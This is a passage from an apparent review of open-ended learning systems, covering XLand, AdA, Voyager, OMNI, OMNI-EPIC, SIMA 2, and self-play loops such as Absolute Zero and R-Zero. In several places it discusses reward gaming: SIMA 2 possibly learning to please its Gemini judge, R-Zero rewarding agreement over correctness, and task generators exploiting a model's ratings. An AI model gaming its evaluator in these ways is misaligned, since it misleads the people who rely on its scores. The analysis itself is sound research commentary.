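| 4 | 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the arena first |
| 5 | 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
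| 6 | later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

Each new strategy gave the other team a new problem. Agents could ride boxes only because the simulator let them move while standing on a box they were gripping. Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage, so even the designers of a small environment may not know how many strategies it allows.

The standard model had 1.6 million parameters. In one run, it took 132.3 million games (31.7 billion frames) and 34 hours of training to reach ramp defence. At that speed, box riding would take about four days. Training never converged with the smallest batches of experience the researchers tried, and fewer stages appeared when they reduced the random variation between arenas.

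New stages arrived irregularly. The first four came within about 110 million games, while the fifth took another 270 million. Six stages are too few to show whether the sequence was ending, but all of them used the same boxes, ramps and walls, and agents can only do a limited number of useful things with those. The skills also transferred poorly. Baker and colleagues tested the agents separately on navigation, construction and memory for hidden objects. Hide-and-seek training helped on some of these tests, but not drastically.

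### How XLand builds a task

DeepMind wanted agents that could play games they had never trained on, so its researchers built an environment, XLand, in which the game itself varies. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, define an XLand task as a combination of three parts:

- The world is a 3D landscape of tiles and ramps, with cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. Each player carries a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or removes an object or player for three.
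- The game gives each player a goal, written as a logical formula about the state of the world.
- The co-players are one or two other players, usually controlled by trained agents with goals of their own.

The formulas use simple statements that the simulator can check, called predicates, such as "I am holding the purple sphere" or "the opponent can see me". A goal joins them with "and", "or" and "not". For example, a player might have to

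(hold the purple sphere AND be near the yellow sphere) OR (see the opponent AND NOT be near the black cube).

When a goal in XLand has two alternatives, meeting either is enough. A player earns 1 point for each time step on which its goal is met. A game lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, so the highest possible score is 900. In hide-and-seek, each player's goal is a single predicate: the seeker must see the opponent, and the hider must not be seen.

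The best strategy in an XLand task depends on the world, the game's goals and the co-players together. Suppose two players each want to hold a sphere. In an open field, the best plan is to run to the nearest one. If the only visible sphere is on a high ledge, a player may have to move another object to climb up. If the co-player removes opponents on sight, it may be better to stay hidden at first.

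Stooke and colleagues estimate that worlds of nine by nine tiles allow more than 10¹⁶ different layouts. A goal can have up to three alternatives, each joining three of about 200 predicates, which allows more than 10³⁷ two-player games. DeepMind reports that each agent in the last round of training played about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, for a total of 3.4 million different tasks. Each agent therefore played fewer than one in 10³¹ of the possible games.

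Many of these tasks require the same skill. For instance, holding a purple sphere and holding a yellow one are separate goals, but Stooke and colleagues expect them to be equally hard. Still, XLand tasks can require cooperation, pursuit, memory or climbing, depending on how the parts combine, so they vary much more than rearranged mazes do.

### Filters, populations and generations

Most random XLand tasks are too easy or too hard for a given agent. Before using a proposed task, the training program has the agent attempt it ten times and does the same with a player that acts at random. It accepts the task if it passes three tests:

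1. The agent rarely gets a high score.
2. The agent almost always beats the random player by some margin.
3. The random player's average score is low.

The invented tasks below use example thresholds from Stooke and colleagues: the agent must never score above 450, it must beat a random policy by more than 2 points in all ten attempts, and the random policy must average below 5.

| Proposed task | Agent's ten scores | Random player's average | Decision |
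|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a sphere lying nearby | 700 to 850 | 3 | Reject: too easy |
| Stay away from the black cube | 300 to 440 | 400 | Reject: random play is good enough |
| Fetch a sphere from an upper floor | 40 to 200 | 0 | Accept |
| Build a ramp, then fetch the sphere | 0 each time | 0 | Reject: too hard |

The filter excludes the ramp task, just as it would an impossible one. The agent can't train on the ramp task until it has learned enough from other tasks to score on it reliably.

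Thresholds that work well early in training may work badly later, so Stooke and colleagues let them evolve. In population-based training, several agents learn side by side, each with its own thresholds. The program periodically compares them on a separate set of validation tasks. If one agent is at least as good as another on every measure and better on at least one, a copy of the stronger agent, with slightly altered settings, replaces the weaker one.

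To make tasks comparable, the researchers divided an agent's score on each task by an estimate of the best score that known agents could achieve. They focused mainly on the bottom half of the results, because an agent can have a good average while failing completely on many tasks. A 10th-percentile score of 23% means that the agent scores below 23% of the estimated best on only a tenth of the tasks. They also tracked participation, the share of tasks on which the agent earns any reward.

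The outermost loop runs over generations. Each new population starts by imitating the best agent of the previous one, which also joins the pool of co-players. In the first two generations, an agent earned a point for meeting its goal, another for undoing it, and another for meeting it again, which pushed it to explore and change its surroundings. After these two generations, participation on held-out tasks had reached 91%, but the median score was 79% and the 10th-percentile score only 23%.

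Generations three to five trained on the ordinary reward. By the end, participation was 95%, the 10th-percentile score was 82% and the median was 112%. Scores on the test tasks were relative to a fixed group of earlier agents, so a newer agent could exceed 100%. The later agents mostly improved by scoring steadily where earlier ones had scored only occasionally. In Capture the Flag, the fourth-generation agent could take the opponent's cube but often got lost on the way home, while the fifth-generation agent usually found its way back. When a ball kept rolling down a slope, the fourth-generation agent repeatedly lifted and dropped it for a few moments of reward, but the fifth-generation agent often trapped it against a wall.

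The researchers also kept training the fourth generation for as long as the fifth, but the fifth still overtook it. A fresh network that began by imitating the old one got further than the old one did with continued training. This resembles the Kinetix results, where changes to the learner prolonged progress on the same tasks.

Choosing the right tasks mattered most to the XLand agents' scores. Stooke and colleagues removed parts of the method one after another in 20-billion-step runs and compared 10th-percentile scores. Replacing population-based training with a fixed set of eight agents lowered the score by about 20%. Also replacing the network, whose design follows the structure of the goals, lowered it by roughly another 30%. Removing only the task filter lowered it by about 65%.

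### What the agents could do on held-out tasks

The main test set had 1,678 combinations of world and game, each with seven different co-players. The final agent never scored on a few percent of these tasks. Stooke and colleagues found these tasks impossible even for a person, mostly because they required an opponent to hold an object or stand on a particular floor. The agent earned some reward on every other task, but this is weak evidence of competence, since one rewarded step out of 900 is enough. The 10th-percentile score is better evidence, although it compares the agent with other agents rather than with perfect play.

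The researchers also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including some that the generator could produce rarely or never. In one, a pyramid stood on an upper floor with no ramp, a situation that never arose in training. The agent threw objects about until a slab landed against the ledge, froze it there and walked up. DeepMind says such behaviour often looks accidental but occurs consistently.

The agent failed completely at other hand-made tasks. It fell into a chasm and stayed there, because its training worlds had no inescapable places. It could not build several ramps in a row to climb several floors. In another task, the co-player would follow the agent anywhere, but the agent never tried leading it to a certain floor, which was all the task required.

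XLand had evidently given the agent skills that it could reuse in further training. Stooke and colleagues trained it for about 30 minutes on each of several hand-made tasks, and its average score rose from 39% to 77% of the 900-point maximum. New agents given the same 30 minutes averaged 9%, and most never scored. With this training, the XLand agent also learned to lead the follower in an easy version of that task.

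### AdA learned new rules in a few attempts

The 2021 agents never had to discover how a world worked, because every world worked the same way. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, added "production rules", each with a condition and a result. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both vanish and a purple cube appears. The program can hide some or all of a rule from the player, who then has to experiment. The researchers put the number of possible tasks at more than 10⁴⁰.

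DeepMind's agent, AdA, gets several trials at the same task, each lasting between 10 and 40 seconds. It keeps its memory when the world resets between trials. Its network weights stay fixed, so any improvement has to come from that memory. In this approach, called meta-reinforcement learning, training on many tasks teaches the network how to learn a new one.

In one held-out task, some combinations of objects lead to the goal and others to a dead end. With one or two trials, AdA tries different pairs. Once it has found the right one, it fetches the objects by a shorter route in later trials, and after eight trials it does nearly as well as a version trained specifically on the task. Extra trials improved its score on more than 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks from the generator.

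Bauer and colleagues also compared AdA with people on 30 hand-made tasks. Both improved at a similar rate from one trial to the next. The people reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the comparison is better evidence of how fast AdA adapts than of who plays better. AdA beat them on some tasks that required fine control, but it failed one they could solve, in which a player has to use one object to move another, a situation that is extremely rare in XLand.

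The experiments measured several possible causes of this ability:

- **Choice of tasks.** AdA did much better when it trained on tasks selected for it than on random ones. One method was a filter like the 2021 one, with a control player that did nothing. The other was a form of Prioritized Level Replay, which did better still, especially when AdA had many trials. Both gradually moved to more complex tasks, although neither aimed at complexity.
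- **Model size.** Performance rose as the main part of the network grew from 6 million to 265 million parameters, and larger models gained more from extra trials. But the largest one did worse than a model of 23 million parameters unless it first learned from a smaller teacher.
- **Memory.** Longer memory helped, over a range from 600 to 4,200 time steps.
- **Number of tasks.** A pool of 25 billion tasks gave better results on held-out tasks than one of 200 million, and the larger of two models gained more.
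- **Complexity of tasks.** When the tasks were too simple, making the model larger helped less.

Most of these comparisons used a single training run per setting, because scores had varied little between runs. In XLand, adding tasks still helped when the pool already held hundreds of millions, whereas agents in CoinRun gained almost nothing from levels beyond the first few thousand. The difference is presumably because new combinations of rules, goals and layouts in XLand kept requiring something different from the agent. The test tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks, so a higher score shows only that AdA had become better at XLand.

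### General capability or one family of worlds?

DeepMind's XLand paper has "generally capable agents" in its title, but its text more cautiously describes agents that "are starting to be generally capable within this task space". Good evidence supports the cautious version. One agent could play thousands of unfamiliar games, improvise a ramp and adapt quickly to tasks it had failed, whereas AlphaZero could do nothing comparable.

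One objection is that all these games belong to one family. They share the same controls, shapes and basic physics, and every goal is a formula built from a short list of relations such as near, on, see and hold. DeepMind writes that agents receive their goals as text, but a commenter on *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained* warns that this doesn't mean they understand language, because the agent's design fits the goals too closely. In the replacement experiment, a network without that special design did considerably worse, which supports the warning.

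AdA partly answers the objection, since it had to work out how objects transform. But people also fixed the form of those transformations, and the agents' failures support the objection. The 2021 agents fell into chasms, which their training worlds never contained, and AdA could not use one object to push another. Watching a demonstration by a specially trained agent improved AdA's play. Human demonstrations also sometimes worked remarkably well in early trials, but Bauer and colleagues concluded that they could not overcome the limits of the tasks AdA had trained on. The objection therefore seems right about the limits of the evidence, since the agents became general players of XLand but none of these tests took them outside it.

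Further research has been limited by the computing power it requires. *XLand-100B* (2024), which presents a dataset for training agents that adapt from recent experience, explains that training on many different tasks takes a lot of computation, so much of the earlier work used very simple tasks or small sets of hard ones. To reduce the computation needed, Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) rebuilt XLand's system of rules and goals in a flat grid world, *XLand-MiniGrid*, with open code and millions of ready-made tasks. It runs at millions of steps per second on graphics processors, whereas each of DeepMind's 2021 agents handled about 50,000 on eight specialised chips. The two speeds aren't directly comparable, because the grid world has no 3D images or realistic physics. The tasks were challenging for Nikulin and colleagues' first baseline agents, which leaves room to study how long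 progress lasts. But a grid version of XLand can't show whether skills carry over to a different kind of world. DeepMind later worked on that problem with its agent SIMA 2, using commercial video games and generated worlds.

### Why did progress slow or stop?

The XLand runs produced new learnable tasks throughout. From the third generation on, the filter selected steadily stronger opponents, more competitive games and goals that required more changes to the world. Scores on held-out tasks also rose, and these tests were broader than the ones used for POET or the maze experiments. XLand did better in both respects than hide-and-seek, where new strategies appeared at long intervals and helped little on other tests.

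People had built the physics, objects, predicates, production rules and task generator in advance. The training loop could select from the proposed tasks and shift its thresholds, but it could not add new kinds of relations or objects. DeepMind's researchers expanded the 2021 task space into the larger one used for AdA.

It is less clear what limited progress inside that space. Stooke and colleagues trained five generations, and DeepMind described the scores as still improving, so there is no sign that the 2021 agents had reached a plateau. Stooke and colleagues call the process potentially open-ended, limited only by the range of the environment and by the agent's network. When Bauer and colleagues compared AdA models of different sizes, they stopped training before it had converged, although improvement had slowed for every model. The horizon of about a month that Hughes and colleagues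 give for AdA may therefore reflect the length of the training as much as a real limit.

AdA is unlikely to have slowed for lack of tasks. Its main run lasted 100 billion steps, and the shortest trial took 75 steps. Even if every trial had been that short and every task new, AdA could have attempted only about 5% of the 25 billion tasks in its pool.

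## What changed when language models chose the next task?

A large language model can describe a new kind of task in a sentence and, if it programs well enough, write the code for it, whereas XLand's generator was limited to relations and rules that its designers wrote. The model's training text also contains a great deal about what people find worth doing. Starting in 2023, researchers used such models to pick an agent's next task, often in Minecraft or similar games.

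### Why Minecraft?

Minecraft is a game about mining, crafting and building. It generates new terrain for each world and has no storyline or final goal, so players decide for themselves what to do. This makes it closer than chess or hide-and-seek to what open-endedness researchers want to study.

But Minecraft supplies a lot of structure. Its recipes fix which materials make which tools, and a player often needs one tool to mine the material for the next. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) gives one route to a diamond. The player collects three logs, makes a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe, mines 11 blocks of cobblestone, makes a stone pickaxe and a furnace, mines and smelts three pieces of iron ore, makes an iron pickaxe, and mines the diamond. Minecraft's designers have therefore already provided a long series of tasks, from easy to very hard, in which earlier tasks prepare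 the player for later ones. The series is finite because the recipes form a fixed list.

People have written a lot about Minecraft. *MineDojo* (2022) turned the game into a research platform with thousands of tasks described in ordinary language, and gathered YouTube videos, wiki pages and Reddit posts about the game for agents to learn from. This material helps an agent that can read, but it also makes it harder to tell whether the agent has discovered something or merely recalled it.

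### Voyager and its skill library

Voyager connects OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to a Minecraft character. GPT-4 doesn't see the screen. It reads a text description of the character's situation and writes short programs, which call ready-made functions for moving, mining and crafting. The system repeats five steps:

1. Propose a task. GPT-4 receives the general aim of discovering as many different things as possible, the character's inventory and surroundings, and lists of the tasks completed and failed so far. It then suggests one task, such as crafting a stone pickaxe.
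2. Write a program. GPT-4 writes code for the task and can reuse the five most relevant programs from a library of earlier ones.
3. Run the program. Error messages and reports from the game, for instance that the character is two planks short, go back to GPT-4 for the next attempt.
4. Check the result. A separate GPT-4 prompt decides from the character's state whether the task is complete and, if not, suggests a correction. After four failed rounds, Voyager moves on, though it may return to the task later.
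5. Store the skill. A program that worked goes into the library with a short description, so that Voyager can find it again.

Later skills can build on earlier ones. For example, a program for mining cobblestone can first call the one for crafting a wooden pickaxe.

In three runs of 160 prompting rounds each, Voyager obtained 58, 63 and 67 different items, about 3.3 times as many as the best alternative. On average it made its first wooden tool after 6 rounds, its first stone tool after 11 and its first iron tool after 21. Only one run produced a diamond tool, at round 102. AutoGPT, the strongest of the other language-model agents, took 135 rounds to make an iron tool and never made a diamond one. Voyager's set-up helped it somewhat, since a character that died came back with its inventory intact.

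The researchers then changed one part at a time. One version chose each task at random from 101 items that Voyager had already shown it could obtain, and it found 93% fewer items, so most of Voyager's success depended on attempting things in a sensible order. Removing the check on results cut the number of items by 73%. Voyager also obtained 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote its programs as when the older GPT-3.5 did. A hand-made curriculum did worse than GPT-4's choices too, but it consisted of the ten steps to a diamond, so it was a poor test of how many different things an agent can find.

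### How much did GPT-4 already know?

Voyager improved because its library and its record of past tasks grew. The weights of GPT-4, the model that used them, never changed during these runs.

One experiment suggests how much the library contributed. Wang and colleagues put Voyager in a new world with an empty inventory and asked it to obtain four items it had not been asked for before: a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a bucket of lava and a compass. With the library, it succeeded in all 12 attempts, taking 18 to 21 rounds on average for each item. Without the library, it succeeded in 11 attempts but took 26 to 36 rounds. The library made Voyager faster, but GPT-4 and the rest of the system could do nearly all of this without it. The library may matter more over longer periods, because in the 160-round runs the version without one tended to level off in the later stages.

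Much of what GPT-4 contributed probably came from Minecraft text in its training data. The researchers say they rely on this knowledge to order the tasks, and they found that giving the system a Minecraft wiki was optional because even GPT-3.5 had learned a lot about the game. GPT-4 sometimes made mistakes, such as calling for a copper sword, which doesn't exist in the game, or trying to burn cobblestone as fuel. A version of Minecraft with altered recipes would help separate recall from discovery, because an agent that relied on memory would keep failing until the game's messages corrected it.

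This also affects whether Voyager counts as open-ended under Hughes and colleagues' definition, which depends on the observer. An observer who had never heard of Minecraft might find each new item surprising and learn from the sequence, while one who knew all the recipes could predict most of it.

Voyager's range of tasks was also narrower than the game's, because the proposer was limited by what the verifier could check. GPT-4's instructions ruled out placing, planting, trading and even building, which the game is best known for, because the system could not confirm such tasks from the character's inventory and status. When people looked at the screen and gave feedback, Voyager did build a house and a portal.

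### Choosing tasks that people would find interesting

Methods that select tasks by difficulty can favor trivial variations of tasks the agent has already learned. Suppose an agent can reliably collect two pieces of wood and manages to collect seven about half the time. If tasks are scored by p(1−p), where p is the pass rate, collecting seven scores as high as any new skill with the same pass rate. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) tried to solve this in *OMNI* by asking a language model which tasks people would find interesting.

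OMNI first estimates learning progress, meaning how fast the pass rate on a task is changing. It keeps two running averages of the pass rate, one of which responds more slowly. Leaving out some adjustments, including one that gives more weight to tasks with low pass rates, the score is

learning progress = |p_recent − p_gradual|.

The score counts drops in pass rate as well as gains, so a task that the agent is forgetting also gets more practice. The coin-flip task, which would always get the highest score under p(1−p), scores near zero here because its pass rate stays at 0.5.

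The language model then reads a list of tasks the agent does well and judges which other tasks would be interesting to learn next. OMNI multiplies the sampling weight of every task judged boring by 0.001. For example, suppose collecting seven pieces of wood has a weight of 0.10 and making a stone pickaxe has a weight of 0.02. Between these two tasks, learning progress alone would give the wood task 83% of the practice. If the model judges only the wood task boring, that share falls to about 0.5%.

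Zhang and colleagues tested the method in three simulated worlds. In Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, they kept 15 tasks, added 90 repetitive ones such as collecting a larger number of logs, and mixed in 1,023 that the agent always failed. BabyAI gives an agent up to five instructions in a small grid of rooms. AI2-THOR simulates a realistic kitchen, with no limit on the number of possible tasks. The table shows the median number of tasks the agents learned across ten runs.

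| World | Training steps | Random tasks | Learning progress only | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | 100 million | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI | 100 million | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR kitchen | 1 million | 0 | 2 | 13 |

A task counted as learned at a pass rate of 20% in the first two worlds and 60% in the kitchen. In Crafter, OMNI's agents learned 14 of the 15 original tasks, while agents trained with learning progress alone learned 9. OMNI's agents also learned more of the repetitive tasks, although the filter had steered practice away from those tasks.

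OMNI did almost as well with the language model as with a perfect filter that knew which tasks the researchers considered interesting. However, the boring tasks were easy to recognise. In the main test they differed from the original tasks only by a number, and in two further tests they were combinations of existing tasks or the same task reworded. The results are good evidence that a language model can spot near-duplicates, but much weaker evidence that it can tell which of two quite different skills will prove useful later, as it would need to do when choosing tasks over a long run.

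In the kitchen, GPT-4 also had to invent the tasks and write the conditions for completing them. In one example, the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato but could not pick up the apple. GPT-4 suggested slicing the potato, picking up the knife and finding the coffee machine. OMNI did better here partly because the random tasks it was compared with could require up to ten conditions in a row and were mostly far too hard. Zhang and colleagues also warn against optimising too hard for the model's ratings, because they expect that a task generator trained this way would find tasks that the model rated highly but that weren't really interesting.

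### Environments written as code

OMNI could choose goals in a kitchen it could not change. In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) removed this restriction by having a language model write the environment as well. In PlayTrain, people described each game before a model programmed it, whereas OMNI-EPIC generates its own descriptions.

It starts from a few example tasks and keeps an archive of everything it has tried. For each new task, a language model is given similar tasks from the archive, both learned and failed, and describes a new one. The model then writes a Python program that sets up the scene, updates it after each action, calculates the reward and decides when an attempt ends. If the program doesn't run, the model gets the error messages and up to five chances to fix it. With a separate prompt, a language model compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive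 and discards it if it isn't interestingly different.

An agent then trains on the task, starting from a copy of the agent that learned the most similar task. A separate function, also written by the language model, checks whether the agent has succeeded. If it hasn't, the model can simplify the scene or change the reward before the agent tries again.

The researchers first ran OMNI-EPIC for 200 iterations without training any agents, assuming that every task could be learned. The three starting tasks had no moving objects, but the system later designed moving platforms, buttons, levers, ball games with moving targets, and deliveries across several rooms. This shows that a language model can produce widely varied environments, but not that an agent could learn the tasks in them.

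In five shorter runs, OMNI-EPIC actually trained agents, using a wheeled robot with six possible actions. In the run the paper shows in detail, agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the system rejected one more as uninteresting. Some tasks clearly built on others. After agents had crossed a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, OMNI-EPIC combined the two, and an agent learned the combination. After an agent failed to push a box onto a moving platform, later tasks with platforms left out the box.

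Faldor and colleagues extended ANNECS, POET's count of new environments created and solved, to include only those a language model also finds interesting. The count was still rising when they ran out of computing power, which they call a new high point for the field. That seems generous given the length of the runs. Enhanced POET tried to create new environments about 400 times in a run, while the run above produced 23 tasks. The count of solved tasks is also uncertain, because human judgements matched the success function only 72.7% of the time in a study with 50 people. Still, OMNI-EPIC created far more varied tasks than POET.

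*Eurekaverse* (2024) applied a similar idea to robotics. A language model wrote code for obstacle courses, and a four-legged robot trained on them in simulation.

### SIMA 2 learns from another model's tasks

Voyager had ready-made functions to control its character, and the OMNI agents ran in fairly simple simulations. SIMA 2 (SIMA Team, 2025) plays commercial video games as a person would, by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. DeepMind built it by further training a small version of its Gemini language model, so its weights do change as it learns.

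Most of its training data is human gameplay, some of it from pairs in which one person gave instructions and the other carried them out. DeepMind then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks suggested mainly by people. Without this training, the same small Gemini model completed only 3.2% of the tasks in the games used for training, and a larger Gemini model completed 7.0%.

The trained agent could also complete tasks in games it had not played in training. In Minecraft, it succeeded in at least some attempts at 26 of 50 kinds of task from MineDojo. To improve further in a new game, it works in a loop with two other Gemini models. The first sets a task based on the current situation that the agent can probably achieve. After the agent attempts it, the second scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success. SIMA 2 then trains on the scored attempts,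 and the first model can use the results to set tasks that target the agent's weak skills.

The SIMA Team tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game. It first came out in 2024, so Gemini's training data contained less about it than about Minecraft. The team began with a fixed list of tasks. SIMA 2 at first succeeded on less than a quarter of them, but after several rounds of training it passed the threshold on all of them, and its average score exceeded that of experienced human players. However, the same Gemini model provided the training reward and the final scores. Some of the improvement could therefore come from SIMA 2 learning to do what that model scores highly, even though the researchers had adjusted its scoring to agree with human preferences.

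In a second experiment in ASKA, Gemini set the tasks as well, and SIMA 2 learned to use the game's unfamiliar crafting menu. People then spent an hour directing the agent through the game's series of technologies. It got much further than the version without this training and built a shelter. This result is harder to dismiss because these are milestones in the game and don't depend on how Gemini scored a video.

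The same loop can run in worlds that no programmer has written. Genie 3 is a world model, a neural network that generates the next view of a scene in response to a player's actions. It can create a photorealistic street or forest from a description or a starting image. The SIMA Team trained SIMA 2 in generated cities and tested it in generated natural landscapes. Its scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks. Most tasks involved finding something, such as a lollipop in a sweet shop or a red mushroom in the wild. Gemini also scored these results, and the researchers call the experiment preliminary. Still, it tests transfer more broadly than most earlier work on curricula did, because the test reuses none of the training scenes or tasks.

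Learning to play games lowered SIMA 2's score by about 15% on a mathematics competition and 20% on a set of hard science questions, compared with the original Gemini model. The SIMA Team regard these losses as modest, but many such losses would be a serious problem for an agent meant to keep learning for a long time.

### A wider range of tasks, with new limits

Code removes most of the limits set by POET's terrain encoding, because a program can in principle describe any environment a computer can simulate. OMNI-EPIC doesn't yet have this freedom, since all its tasks run in one physics simulator. Even if a language model could write any program, it would still be limited to the ideas it comes up with. This limit is harder to detect than a fixed list of obstacles, because the model can keep producing new task descriptions after the skills they require have started to repeat.

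Faldor and colleagues searched online and found no copies of their environments, but they can't rule out that the environments resemble ones in the language model's training data. They argue that such environments would still be useful, and that a growing archive of discoveries could lead the model beyond what people have written. The first argument is convincing because people have described far more skills than any of these agents has learned, so an agent could improve for a long time on familiar ideas. The second is still a hypothesis, and testing it would take much longer runs than any described here.

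| System | What improved | Length of the experiments | Judge of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | A library of programs | 160 prompting rounds | GPT-4, from text |
| OMNI | One agent per run | 1 million to 100 million steps | The simulator, using GPT-4's conditions in the kitchen |
| OMNI-EPIC | A collection of specialists | 23 tasks in the run shown in detail | Code written by a language model |
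| SIMA 2 | One agent | Repeated rounds in ASKA and in generated cities | Gemini, from video |

Voyager and the OMNI-EPIC runs that included training kept producing new learnable tasks for as long as the researchers continued them. The clearest sign of this in SIMA 2 is that the agent mastered a new kind of menu and reached later stages of ASKA. None of these experiments has a record as long as POET's.

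SIMA 2's results in natural landscapes are the best evidence on held-out tasks. Voyager also handled new requests in a new world, but mostly without needing what it had stored. Zhang and colleagues tested the kitchen agents only on tasks that had come up in training, and Faldor and colleagues did not test their specialists on anything beyond their own training tasks.

The experimenters decided when to stop, usually because of cost. Only the version of Voyager without a library was already levelling off by then. We therefore know very little about the limits of these systems.

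People supplied the games, simulators and prompts, as well as the writing from which the language models had learned what to try next. SIMA 2 also needed human gameplay. In each of these systems, the model that chose the tasks stayed fixed while a library grew or a separate agent learned. The task-choosing model's prompt could include earlier successes and failures, but the model never trained on them, unlike language models that learn from problems they set themselves.

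## Why do language models that set their own problems stop improving?

In a proposer-solver loop, a language model writes problems, and the same model or a copy of it tries to solve them. The proposer trains on a reward for problems of suitable difficulty, and the solver trains on a reward for right answers, so the problems should get harder as the solver improves. PAIRED similarly had one network build mazes for another, but a language model can write any problem that fits into text.

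Two systems show the main ways to decide which answers are right. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu et al., 2025) checked answers by running code, and *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu et al., 2025) took a vote among the solver's own answers. Both papers reported quick gains without any human-written problems. Later studies ran similar loops for longer and found that the gains can stop, and sometimes reverse, within a few hundred updates.

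### Absolute Zero checks answers by running code

In Absolute Zero, one model both sets the tasks and solves them. Each task is built from a short Python program, such as one that doubles a number and adds 3, together with an input and the resulting output. One of these three parts is missing, and the solver has to work it out.

- In a deduction task, the solver sees the program and the input 5, and has to predict the output, 13.
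- In an abduction task, it sees the program and the output 13, and has to find an input that produces it.
- In an induction task, it sees a description and half of a set of inputs and outputs, and has to write the program. The verifier tests this program on the other half.

For the first two types, the proposer writes the program and the input, and Python supplies the output, so a proposer that misunderstands its own program can't create a wrong answer key. The system runs each program twice and discards it if it crashes, uses a forbidden software package or gives different outputs.

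The solver attempts each task several times to determine the proposer's reward. The reward is 0 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, and otherwise 1 − r, where r is the share of attempts that succeed. With eight attempts, the reward is 0.5 for a task solved four times and 0.875 for a task solved once. The reward is therefore highest for tasks that the solver rarely gets right, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. A reward of r(1 − r) would be highest when half the attempts succeed. The proposer's prompt also includes a few earlier tasks and an instruction to produce something different.

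The researchers started the loop with a single program that returns its input. They used Alibaba's open Qwen language models. The average score of a 7-billion-parameter version specialised for code rose from 23.9 to 39.1 on six mathematics benchmarks, although it had trained only on code tasks. Its average on three programming benchmarks rose from 56.6 to 61.6. Larger models gained more overall: 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. On tests that resembled the training tasks, the two larger models were still improving after 200 updates, but the smallest appeared to level off.

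Training the proposer contributed little. With the general 7-billion-parameter model, the full system raised the overall average from 39.8 to 46.8. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and just prompted the model for tasks, the average still reached 45.4. Leaving out the examples of earlier tasks lowered the average more, to 43.8.

"Zero data" describes only this stage of training, because the model had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code. Its final average was almost the same as the 46.7 of Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. That is impressive for a loop with no human-written problems, but the loop may mostly have taught the model to use abilities it already had. If so, we would expect large gains early and much smaller ones later.

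### R-Zero takes a vote

Most questions don't come with a program that computes the answer. R-Zero is designed for mathematics questions in ordinary language, and starts with two copies of the same model, a proposer and a solver. In each iteration, the proposer trains while the solver stays fixed, and then the solver trains on the proposer's new questions.

The solver answers each question several times, and the program groups matching answers. If s is the share of answers in the largest group, the proposer's reward is

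min(s, 1 − s),

minus a penalty when the question is worded like others in the same batch. With eight attempts, the reward before the penalty is as follows.

| Answers in the largest group | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The solver then trains on questions from the middle of this range, and earns a reward of 1 whenever it gives the majority answer. If the majority answer is right, s equals the pass rate p, and the proposer's reward is highest where p(1−p) is highest. But s only measures agreement, and a model's answers can agree and still be wrong. The three invented questions below all earn the maximum reward.

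| Question | Right answer | The solver's eight answers | s | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard but sound | 12 | 12 four times, four others once each | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Contains a common trap | 15 | 12 four times, 15 twice, two others once each | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Leaves out a necessary fact | None | 12 four times, four others once each | 0.5 | Undefined |

Training on the question with the trap makes the four wrong answers more likely and the two right ones less likely. The solver can't learn anything from the question with the missing fact, but it still earns reward for answering 12.

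Training a solver on the majority vote of its own answers can work if the solver is usually right. Suppose a question has only two plausible answers and the solver picks the right one 60% of the time. The majority of nine attempts is then right 73% of the time, which makes it a better training target than a single attempt. If the solver's accuracy is only 40%, the majority is right just 27% of the time, and training on it does harm. A model that succeeds in setting itself harder questions will therefore tend to train on less accurate answers. VentureBeat reports that the true accuracy of R-Zero's majority answers was 79% in the first iteration and fell as the questions became more difficult.

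The early results were still good. According to the *R-Zero* project page, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B averaged 42.6 on mathematics benchmarks before training and 48.1, 48.4 and 49.1 after the first three iterations. More than four-fifths of the improvement came in the first iteration. Questions from an untrained proposer raised the average to only 44.4, so training the proposer seems to have mattered more in *R-Zero* than in Absolute Zero.

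### The gains reversed after three iterations

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) ran R-Zero for five iterations. The average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B fell from 49.1 after the third iteration to 42.9 after the fifth, almost back to the untrained model's score. The 8-billion-parameter version fell from a peak of about 54.7 to 53.1, keeping most of its gain over the untrained score of 49.2.

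One explanation is that the questions only looked varied. R-Zero's repetition penalty compares the wording of questions only within a single batch, so the proposer can repeat questions from earlier iterations or reuse the same calculation in a different story. For instance, a question about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits uses the same pair of equations as one about the wheels of cars and motorcycles.

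To measure repetition, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each new question with the three most similar earlier ones. The share it labeled as duplicates rose from 71% to 84% during R-Zero's run. Both figures are probably too high, because GPT-4o was instructed to count questions with the same core method as duplicates and to choose "duplicate" when in doubt. A match also became more likely over time as the collection of past questions grew. However, the share fell from 59% to 53% under the same test in R-Diverse, their improved version, so the difference between the two systems is good evidence of repetition in R-Zero.

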